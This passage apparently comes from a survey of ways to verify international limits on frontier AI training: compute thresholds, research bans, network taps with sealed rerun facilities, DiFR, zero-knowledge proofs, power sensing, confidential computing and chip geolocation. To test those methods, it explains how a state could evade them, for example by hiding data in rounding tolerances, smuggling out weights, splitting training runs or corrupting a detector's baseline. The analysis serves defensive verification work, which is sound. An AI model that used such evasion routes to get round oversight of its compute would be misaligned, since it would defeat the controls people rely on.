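The first three layers can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress on them. The other three could begin with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

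The benefit of combining layers depends on how independent their failures are. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 50% chance of missing a secret project. If their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it one time in eight. But a state that picked only loyal staff would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. If those two always failed together, all three would miss the project one time in four. The hardware layers would fail for different reasons, which is a good argument for developing them even if human sources seem adequate.

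Baker and colleagues' scheme covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it would not catch small experiments. Their conclusions are generally optimistic, like those of the Oxford Martin report, but the two are not fully independent because Miles Brundage worked on both.

### Can access replace technology?

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could start verifying an agreement sooner if they gave inspectors more access. An inspector who can read the code running on a set of chips can tell whether that code is part of a forbidden training run, and this requires no major invention. This access could substitute for monitoring hardware that does not exist yet.

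Inspecting the code may reveal a model's design and weights, which in some circumstances could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might live on site with limited contact with their own country. If AI were advancing quickly, what the inspectors learned might be out of date within months or a couple of years.

A state could protect its secrets by giving up some use of its chips instead. Inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre has been unplugged, but a shutdown stops valuable and perhaps critical services. A milder option is to slow the connections between groups of about 128 chips, so the groups can't efficiently train a large model together. The chips could still run a chatbot, though perhaps not a service that handles images or video.

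The AI Frontiers commentary argues for the most access. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies and read their messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Many companies already log most of this, and inspectors could use AI systems to search the logs for violations. The commentary accepts that trade secrets would leak, but argues that they already leak through job changes, spying and hacking.

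This proposal would probably detect most violations at a cooperating company, and it shows that a slowdown does not strictly have to wait for new technology. The argument about secrets is weaker. Theft obtains only some secrets and may fail, whereas inspectors would see nearly everything. If the agreement collapsed, the country that had been behind could resume the race with its rival's methods. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement describes this danger. The commentary also cites the American and Russian inspectors who used to count warheads at each other's bases, but counting warheads did not teach them how to build one, while reading an AI company's code could teach inspectors a great deal about building its models.

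### Why agreements would limit compute

AI developers need compute, algorithms and data. Most proposals focus on compute because chips are physical, expensive and made by few companies. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset in moments, and nobody can easily prove that they have deleted every copy. Training the largest models also takes so many chips that a limit on training compute would not affect most users of AI.

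*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a full draft of an agreement built around limits on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

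| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The ban would have covered some models that already existed in 2025. Developers used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have constant physical access until chips could do more of the monitoring. The halt might end once researchers had a years-long record of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

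Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan has major downsides. It would give up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these downsides because they think racing to superintelligence could cause human extinction. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

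The 16-chip limit supports the limit on training because an owner of unmonitored chips could break the ban only very slowly. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its rated speed, 16 of them would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

This barrier weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

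Applied to the draft agreement, the same rate gives the following results.

| Years after signing | Operations needed to match a model trained at the original 10²⁴ limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 2 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 3 weeks |

Shortly after the fourth year, the number falls below 10²². Anyone could then train a model as capable as the best the agreement originally allowed, without permission and on unmonitored chips.

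The coalition could lower its thresholds, as the draft allows, but it would soon be regulating ordinary equipment. To maintain the five-year barrier after four years, it would have to limit unmonitored owners to a fifth of the computing power of one H100. Better chips would make the problem worse, because the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30 per cent a year.

Erosion matters less if governments mainly fear falling behind. Better algorithms also help whoever has the most compute, so the largest data centres would probably still produce the most capable models. But if a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself, a fixed threshold only delays when many people can reach it.

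A developer could also get round a compute limit by spreading a training run over many sites. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, and research since then has reduced how much data the sites need to exchange. This is why Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than buildings. Harack and colleagues think that checking a random sample of small jobs in monitored data centres would be enough to catch a large run split into a thousand pieces, though sampling can't detect work on chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

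Limits on training also don't cover improvements that developers make afterwards. Reasoning models give better answers when they compute for longer during inference, and developers can adjust a finished model using relatively little compute. A verifier would need to know where every copy of the model was to control either activity. Scher and Thiergart think the best hope is to keep the weights in a few guarded data centres. This doesn't work once a developer has published the weights, and some small models can run on a laptop.

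### Checking that nobody is doing forbidden research

The MIRI draft would slow the erosion by banning research that makes frontier AI more capable or undermines verification. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that a legal ban would cut such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If efficiency then improved at a tenth of its former rate, the four years in the example would become about 42. But progress might not fall in proportion to effort, especially if the remaining researchers were among the best or had help from capable AI.

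A research ban is harder to verify than any of the other claims because an experiment can be very small. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100s for about half of those innovations. Eight H100s is half of what the draft agreement would let anyone own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small.

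Two facts make the task less hopeless. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Also, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research at the frontier.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, though five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Some are old methods, including search warrants, sting operations and auditors who work full time inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have worked inside power plants since 1978. Article IX of the draft, which covers research restrictions, also provides for interviews with researchers and a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. Newer measures include AI systems that read a company's code and report only possible violations.

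One of the most useful proposals is for inspectors to review every training run in monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but would have trouble using it at scale, because inspectors would see it as soon as it ran in a large data centre.

Inspectors could also restrict monitored chips to a list of approved models. Scher prefers this to a list of banned models, because evaluators can't reliably show that an unfamiliar model is incapable of AI research. Media companies' software for blocking unauthorised copies of films and music is similar, and it has a poor record.

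A government could also use these interviews, warrants and workplace surveillance to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Scher considers whistleblower programmes among the least intrusive options, and thinks they and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective against secret projects.

But once AI systems can do this research without human experts, a secret project will need little more than chips and a copy of a capable model, and it may have no researchers who could report it.

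## How can data centre workloads be checked without revealing their contents?

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design in which computers read a developer's code and data and give the inspector only a verdict, so that inspectors don't learn the developer's secrets. The design fits around existing AI chips, so governments would not have to wait for new hardware. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, presents it as a draft for other experts to correct.

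The scheme has five steps.

1. Network taps on the cables copy everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. They convert each stretch of traffic into a cryptographic commitment and send only the commitments to the verifier. The prover stores the traffic itself.
2. Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the commitments at random.
3. The prover delivers the matching data to a sealed facility inside its own data centre, along with the model and the settings needed to repeat the work.
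4. Computers in the facility confirm that the data match the commitments, run the work again and compare the results. They then check the work against the agreement's rules, such as a list of approved models.
5. The facility releases a verdict in a format that both sides have agreed. If it finds a problem, it might name only the commitments concerned.

A prover that cannot produce data matching a commitment has failed the check. Other failures are ambiguous. If a rerun gives a different result, the prover may have lied about the work, or someone may have recorded a setting incorrectly. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate such cases.

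### How commitments work

The commitments are hashes, which are short strings computed from data of any length. The same data always give the same string, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same hash, so the prover cannot rewrite its records undetected after learning which ones the verifier wants to check.

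*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree, which commits to a long list of records with a single hash. The prover hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. To reveal one record out of a million, the prover supplies that record and about 20 hashes. The verifier can then recompute the final hash without seeing any other record.

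A hash hides the data it was computed from only if that data is hard to guess. Chatbots often send their replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the taps hashed each token separately, a verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and match the results to the taps' hashes to read the whole reply. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that one specialised chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

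### Who has to trust what

Each step depends on different assumptions.

| Step | The verifier relies on | The prover relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | All traffic passing through working taps | The taps sending out nothing but commitments |
| Choosing samples | The prover being unable to predict the choice | The verifier's request line carrying nothing back out |
| Supplying data | The prover being unable to match a commitment with different data | The facility having no hidden way out |
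| Rerunning the work | Its own computer in the facility working correctly | The verifier's computer being unable to leak what it sees |
| Releasing the verdict | The prover being unable to alter it | The verdict containing only the agreed answer |

Rival states would struggle to agree on a single computer for checking workloads. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A manufacturer can create a back door by slightly changing a chip's chemistry, without adding any circuits, and even an electron microscope would probably miss it.

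The facility therefore contains at least three sets of computers. The prover, the verifier and a third party each choose a set that they trust. All three sets receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the facility only if all three produce it. The verifier's computers might still hide secrets in their messages, so an optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything they send. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together. Both sides can inspect it with a microscope, which they could not usefully do with a processor.

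Rerunning a large model also requires powerful AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. Cankaya proposes putting each chip under the control of a small, simple computer. This computer passes on the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed result, so a compromised chip can't fake a match.

Harack and colleagues propose a similar facility, which they call a mutually verified data centre, and consider putting it on neutral ground. Cankaya's version might fill only three server racks. Building such a facility in every data centre would keep the prover's secrets on its own premises, but would create more places where they could leak. A few shared sites would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send sensitive data to them.

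### How many checks are enough?

Rerunning everything would take roughly as much computing as the original work, so the scheme relies on random samples. If a fraction *p* of the recorded segments break the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of segments break the rules, the probability that 300 checks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about 95 per cent, as with the missing chips in the earlier example.

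| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of segments break the rules | If 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Three hundred checks work about as well for a billion segments as for a million, so large data centres need proportionally less checking. Repeated audits make detection more likely. A state that breaks the rules in 0.1 per cent of segments would pass 300 checks about three times in four, but if it faced 300 new checks every month, its chance of going undetected for a year would be less than 3 per cent. The verifier can also re-examine old commitments with better software, so methods that do not exist yet could expose past violations.

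Sampling is much weaker against rare violations. If only 10 segments in a million break the rules, 300 checks have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one, and the verifier would need about 300,000 checks to reach 95 per cent. Sampling therefore suits rules against activities that take a lot of computing, such as large training runs, better than bans on particular uses of an approved model, where a single conversation could be a serious violation. Cankaya considers secret misuse of approved models the hardest violation to detect.

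The formula also holds only if every check is accurate. If the facility recognised violations only half the time, the 95 per cent would fall to 78 per cent. If it wrongly flagged one compliant segment in a thousand, 300 checks of a fully compliant state would produce at least one false alarm 26 per cent of the time.

### Why the same work can give different results

False alarms are a risk because AI systems often give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets a total of 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

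The order in which an AI chip adds numbers depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is handling at once, and a different order can give a slightly different result. These tiny differences can change which word a model chooses when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the reply then follows from that word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, even with deliberate randomness turned off.

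Their method allows for these differences by measuring how large each one is. A language model gives every possible next token a score. In most systems, the software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines all of them. If the verifier knows the seed, it can add the same random numbers to the scores from its own rerun and calculate

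*D* = the highest total − the total for the token the prover reported

Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "river", 7.30 for "stream" and 4.20 for "bank". If the prover reported "river", *D* is zero. If it reported "stream", *D* is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it reported "bank", *D* is 3.11, which probably means the prover used a different model or different settings. The verifier averages *D* over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs.

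In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a full model from one that stored its numbers in a compressed 4-bit form. The prover does no extra work, and the verifier can process a finished reply in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating it. Small changes are harder to detect when the two sides use different chips. With one of the models, a slight change in how much randomness the provider used was hard to detect.

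DiFR's first use was to let customers check that cloud companies were running the models they had paid for. A hostile state could hide information in any difference that the verifier tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips working at full capacity could send out 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

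The alternative is to make reruns exact. Cankaya argues that the facility can reproduce every rounding error if the prover records five things: the type of chip, the model's exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a model of 4 billion weights, using software not yet optimised for speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also published software that makes one of its leading models give identical results however many requests it handles at once, reportedly with little loss of speed. Exact reruns therefore look achievable if the prover cooperates, and an agreement could require that cooperation.

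### Watching the exits

Random checks cover only recorded work. A prover could keep perfect records of nine tenths of its computing and leave out the rest. The taps are meant to prevent this by recording all traffic, whether or not the prover declares it.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that can be changed without affecting its contents, because a sender could hide a message there. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing reveals little. Finally, it hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier.

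Some of the overwritten parts must contain random numbers, and the two sides choose these together because anyone choosing them alone could hide a message in them. For each random bit, each side secretly picks a 0 or a 1 and sends the other a commitment to its choice. They then reveal their choices, and the gateway uses 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Neither side can steer the result, because each must fix its choice before seeing the other's.

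Similar equipment already exists. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its trading network. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and the parts to cost less than the engineers' time.

The prover would also have to store its traffic. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, a year's records would fill an estimated 45,000 hard drives costing €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. This estimate covers only the drives, but it is still probably too high because it assumes that every token is sent in its own 200-byte wrapper. More efficient packaging could reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude.

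The gateway makes it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the data centre, though it does not stop anyone from running one. This is a strong defence against secretly training a large model for use elsewhere, because the weights are so large. It is weaker against secret research, because a short sentence may be enough to report that an experiment worked. One of the minor leaks that Cankaya and colleagues could not fully close would carry about 1,000 bits a day, which is enough for such a sentence.

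The design also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway. Equipment inside could in principle send data out by radio waves or power lines, so guards, sensors and filters would have to protect the building. The gateway is still untested. The designers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built devices that perform some of the same functions at that higher speed.

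Taps between the chips inside a data centre could observe training more directly, but those cables carry far more data. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists open questions about these taps, including whether the light signals would need amplifying after a splitter divides them and whether factories could make enough secure taps in time. Cankaya suggests starting with a demonstration on inference alone.

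A verifier could also check what a group of chips is holding in memory. It would fill the memory with random data, then ask for pieces of it from unpredictable positions within a strict time limit. If the chips answered correctly and in time, the verifier could conclude that they had no room left for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes and interrupt their work. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun early experiments with this method.

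### Proofs instead of a shared facility

Zero-knowledge proofs, the idea behind the warhead test described earlier, could remove the need for a shared facility. The prover would commit to its model and then prove that this model produced a given output, without showing the weights to anyone or putting any of its secrets on the verifier's computers.

Many proof systems work by turning a calculation into polynomials (expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1). Two of these polynomials are identical if the prover did the calculation correctly, and different if it changed anything. Two different polynomials of degree one million can be equal at no more than one million values of *x*. If the verifier tests one value chosen at random from 10¹⁸, a false claim has at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing. The verifier can therefore check an enormous calculation with very little work, but the prover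 has to do far more work than running the model would take.

Karvonen and colleagues cite two published measurements. One system took 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after spending 986 seconds on the commitments. If every token needed its own pass, zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, plus 23 days for the commitments.

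According to Cankaya, a single pass in the zkLLM test covered 2,048 tokens, so one pass may be enough for a verifier who only wants to confirm a finished reply. At 803 seconds each, 300 random checks would take about 2.8 days on one chip, or 40 minutes on 100 chips. It is therefore already practical to prove a few hundred samples from a small model, though still far from feasible to prove everything a data centre does.

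These measurements date from 2024 and 2025 and were made on models much smaller than the leading ones. Cankaya notes that zkLLM's proving time grew only with about the square root of the model's size. If that continued, a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as long. Specialised hardware might also cut proving times by a factor of 10 to 100. Rounding is also a problem, because these proofs use whole numbers and do not exactly reproduce an AI chip's arithmetic. Researchers would have to either prove a simulation of every rounding step or accept approximate matches, as DiFR does.

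A "zero knowledge" system can still leak some information. Most systems hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, such as the number of layers. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, lists exactly what outsiders would still learn, including the length of a model's hidden reasoning, how often the service reused stored results, and when the company updated a model. Customers of leading AI companies already receive much of this information. The design hides the total number of requests and which machine handled each one. Negotiators could use such a list to decide whether the leaks were acceptable before anyone installed the system.

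### Cheaper records of training

Proofs are even less practical for training, which repeats a large calculation many thousands of times. Two projects from 2026 instead keep records of a training run and rerun only parts of it. Both require much less computation than proofs, but neither was designed for use between rival states.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a system that would let researchers prove what data they trained on. After every update to the model, it records a hash of the data and a small fingerprint of the weights, made by multiplying the weights by a fixed set of random numbers. The system reruns about 1 per cent of updates, chosen at random. By the sampling formula above, a trainer who slipped in 300 undeclared updates would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught. Changing the model without changing the fingerprint would require altering many weights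 at once, which a rerun would be more likely to expose.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the main tests on two chips, the system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. It caught almost all changes to the data that were large enough to matter in known attacks.

The low overhead depends on a program that runs on the trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour. That assumption may be reasonable for a public ranking of academic models, but not when the trainer is a government with skilled hackers. The verifier also needs the starting and finished models, and it needs the declared data to confirm that the trainer used all of it. A state would be very unlikely to give these to a rival, though it might let a sealed facility examine them.

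*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays another company to adapt an existing model. A committee reruns random parts of the training and compares the gradients, the numbers that determine how each update changes the weights. To allow for rounding differences, the researchers first measured how much the gradients varied in honest runs on ten different GPUs. They chose to compare gradients rather than weights because other steps in an update can mask a deviation before it reaches the weights.

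OVIG increases computation by 14.3 per cent. By keeping records only once every 2,000 steps, it cuts storage by a factor of 1,996. It stopped every attack tested, including one designed with the detection rule in mind. With fixed settings, it wrongly rejected less than 0.5 per cent of honest work.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that OVIG does not keep the data private during a dispute. It also relies on most of the committee being honest and on the training company losing a deposit if it cheats. Losing a deposit is unlikely to deter a state that expects a military advantage. Both projects show that recording a training run can add fairly little overhead, but states would still need the taps and the sealed facility to make the records trustworthy and keep them secret.

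### Listening to the power supply

A verifier can also get some indication of what a chip is doing by measuring its electricity use, without reading any data. Training repeats a cycle of calculating and updating, so its electricity use follows a different pattern from that of answering users.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes an experiment in which a sensor clamped to a power cable of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of training, inference, idling and other work. A detector was trained only on permitted work, using about 1.4 hours of the recordings, and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Running continuously, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm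 in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The false-alarm figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The detector raised no alarms while the chip was answering requests, but that part of the test lasted less than half an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Inspectors could not investigate them all, so they would need other evidence to decide which ones mattered.

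Kimpson describes two earlier detectors, both from 2026, that learned from labelled examples of training and inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's, which also measured current, correctly identified training 97 per cent of the time in types of model it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari's, which used measurements from the chips themselves, reached 98 per cent across nine types of chip. Some unfamiliar disguises reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent in the first study and to 43 per cent in the second, though Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98 per cent with an extra test. Kimpson's approach does not require predicting every disguise, but the experiment did not include the kind that was hardest to detect in the earlier studies. The disguises it did include did not adapt to the detector, as a determined state's would.

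The approach also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out a permitted activity, the detector usually raises constant alarms, which alert the verifier to the problem. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector may learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm when it happens again. The warhead test has a similar weakness because it works only if the reference warhead is real.

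Inspectors could reduce this risk by supervising the recording and later running some training themselves to see whether the detector flags it. They would also have to record on several days. In a rough test, a detector that relied on a short recording from a single day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of permitted work on other days. Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on thousands of chips running many large models.

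Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much hidden computing a data centre's total power use would allow. The operator controls how efficiently the chips run, so it is hard to tell how much energy the declared work used. Suppose the meter shows 100 units of energy and the declared work could have used anywhere from 80 to 100. Up to 20 units might then have powered hidden work. If a rerun showed that the declared work needed at least 97 units, that limit would fall to 3. The calculation also assumes that the declared work really happened, which cannot be confirmed from meter readings. Power sensing is therefore much more useful alongside reruns than alone.

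### What each method reveals and costs

| Claim and method | Information leaked | Cost | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded work was as declared (commitments and reruns in a sealed facility) | The verdict and the number of commitments | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the cost of the AI hardware, and ideally under 1% | Draft design; many of the parts exist |
| No undeclared results left the data centre (gateway) | The commitments | About €22.5 million for drives per 100,000 chips for a year's records, plus the gateways | Design and partial simulation |
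| A given model produced this text (DiFR) | The checker needs the text and the model | One rerun of each sample; nothing extra for the prover | Working software, usable now for published models |
| A given model produced this text (zero-knowledge proof) | Usually the model's architecture, and often the length of the text | 803 seconds per pass for a model with 13 billion parameters, plus commitments | Research prototypes |
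| A training run followed its declared steps (Training Witnesses) | The starting and finished models, and sometimes the data | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Tested on models with up to 2 billion parameters |
| A training run followed its declared steps (OVIG) | The data and model for any part under dispute | 14.3% more computing | Tested on language and image models, with no privacy during disputes |
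| A chip did only the declared kinds of work (power sensing) | When the chip was busy, and roughly with what | Sensors, supervised recordings and investigation of alarms | Tested on one chip and one small model |

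## What can verification features in AI chips add?

Network taps and power sensors monitor an AI chip from outside. A chip could also report on itself, which would be more precise if the other side had good reason to believe the report. Such functions are called hardware-enabled mechanisms, and some already exist.

### How a chip proves a claim

The basic tool is attestation, a signed statement from hardware about what it is or what software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how attestation works on current machines.

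1. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from it. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and this number, so the prover cannot reuse an old report.
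4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expected. It sends its own secret data only if everything matches.

A hash is of little use to a verifier who doesn't know which program produced it. Developers can solve this by publishing source code that always compiles to exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the program and calculate the expected hash, and one honest person doing so is enough to expose a substituted program.

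If an agreement limited the size of training runs, the parties could write a program that counts operations, and each chip could sign a statement that it was running that program. The signature would not show that the program was free of mistakes. The lowest layers of software are also secret, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer about those.

According to Trask and colleagues, the protection holds unless the chip's manufacturer and operator collude. Assuming they won't is reasonable for a hospital renting computers from a cloud company, but much less so between states, because one government may have power over both. If the United States used Nvidia chips to prove its compliance to China, an American company would be vouching for American conduct. Chinese attestations from Huawei chips would have the same problem.

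### Does confidential computing cover large clusters?

Confidential computing combines attestation with encryption. The chip creates a temporary key when a job starts, uses it to encrypt all the job's data in memory, and destroys it when the job ends. The machine's owner can stop the job but cannot read its data.

Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU (the type of chip most developers use for AI) to support confidential computing. Support for groups of chips came later, so Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is out of date in stating in April that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs. By June, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, had tested it on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips in one machine. It slowed inference by about 1 to 3 per cent and training by 10 to 13 per cent. The calculations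 themselves ran at full speed, but the system has to encrypt all the data that the chips exchange, and they exchange more during training. With badly configured software, the slowdown in inference rose to between 30 and 40 per cent.

Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, which Nvidia calls the first of its kind. The cloud company CoreWeave now offers these racks, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026).

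A data centre with 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 such racks, and the connections between machines are still a problem. On the system that Asad and Grunseid used, confidential computing blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, so data must take a slower route through ordinary processors. A newer hardware standard could remove this detour. For now, confidential computing is better suited to checking a finished model than to proving what happened in a frontier training run.

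Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the security was sound. The history of similar products gives reason to doubt that assumption. Ansari lists four attacks or families of attacks on SGX, an earlier Intel system, and notes that designers of confidential computing generally do not try to stop sophisticated physical attacks. Under a treaty, the prover would have the access and time to attempt such attacks, because the chips would be in its own buildings for years.

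### Two pilots

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tested a joint evaluation with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows from a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret test questions.

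Each organisation first published a fake version of its data in the same format. A researcher used these to write the evaluation code, and both organisations read and approved it. The organisations then sent the real model and questions, encrypted, to an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The machine ran the model on the questions, sent the results only to the researcher who had started the job, and shut down.

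Neither side had to show the other its weights or questions, though both saw all the evaluation code and the model's full architecture. If the model had been secret, this would have leaked its architecture. Reaching agreement took most of the time. The process lasted 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and the computation took only 71 seconds of that. Participants wanted a simple sign that the result was sound, like the padlock in a web browser.

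Harack has said that this approach could be applied at scale today. The pilot alone does not support that, because it used a tiny public model and five public questions, so there were no secrets to steal. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 test did not protect any real secrets.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without either side seeing the other's material. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed.

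Even here, AVERI had to trust Google to some extent. The designers had planned to let Google hide parts of its code if those parts used only approved functions that could not send data out. Converting the whole model to such functions proved too much work, so some of the code went unchecked. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the attestation. *Double Blind Evals* lists these gaps and leaves clusters of many machines for future work. The test shows that two organisations with a working relationship can protect real secrets from each other on one chip, but a rival government would probably not accept Google in all three roles.

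### Finding a chip by timing its replies

A chip with a private key can also help to prove where it is. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction, so the chip is no more than

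200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away.

A smuggler can delay the chip's reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make the reply arrive early. Putting another computer near the landmark doesn't help, because that computer lacks the chip's key and has to forward the request. To make the chip look closer, the smuggler would have to extract the key or find a faster connection. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use a limit of 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond round trip.

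The limit is also loose because network equipment and the chip's own processing add delay. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre limit. Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were less enthusiastic in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). They compared timed replies with other methods, including video inspections and asking owners to post their chips in for checking. They concluded that timed replies, backed by physical inspections, were the best option and would produce useful leads about smuggling at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But they thought the method had serious shortcomings that had received too little attention. For example,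 a chip that does not reply may be in the wrong country, broken or disconnected from the internet.

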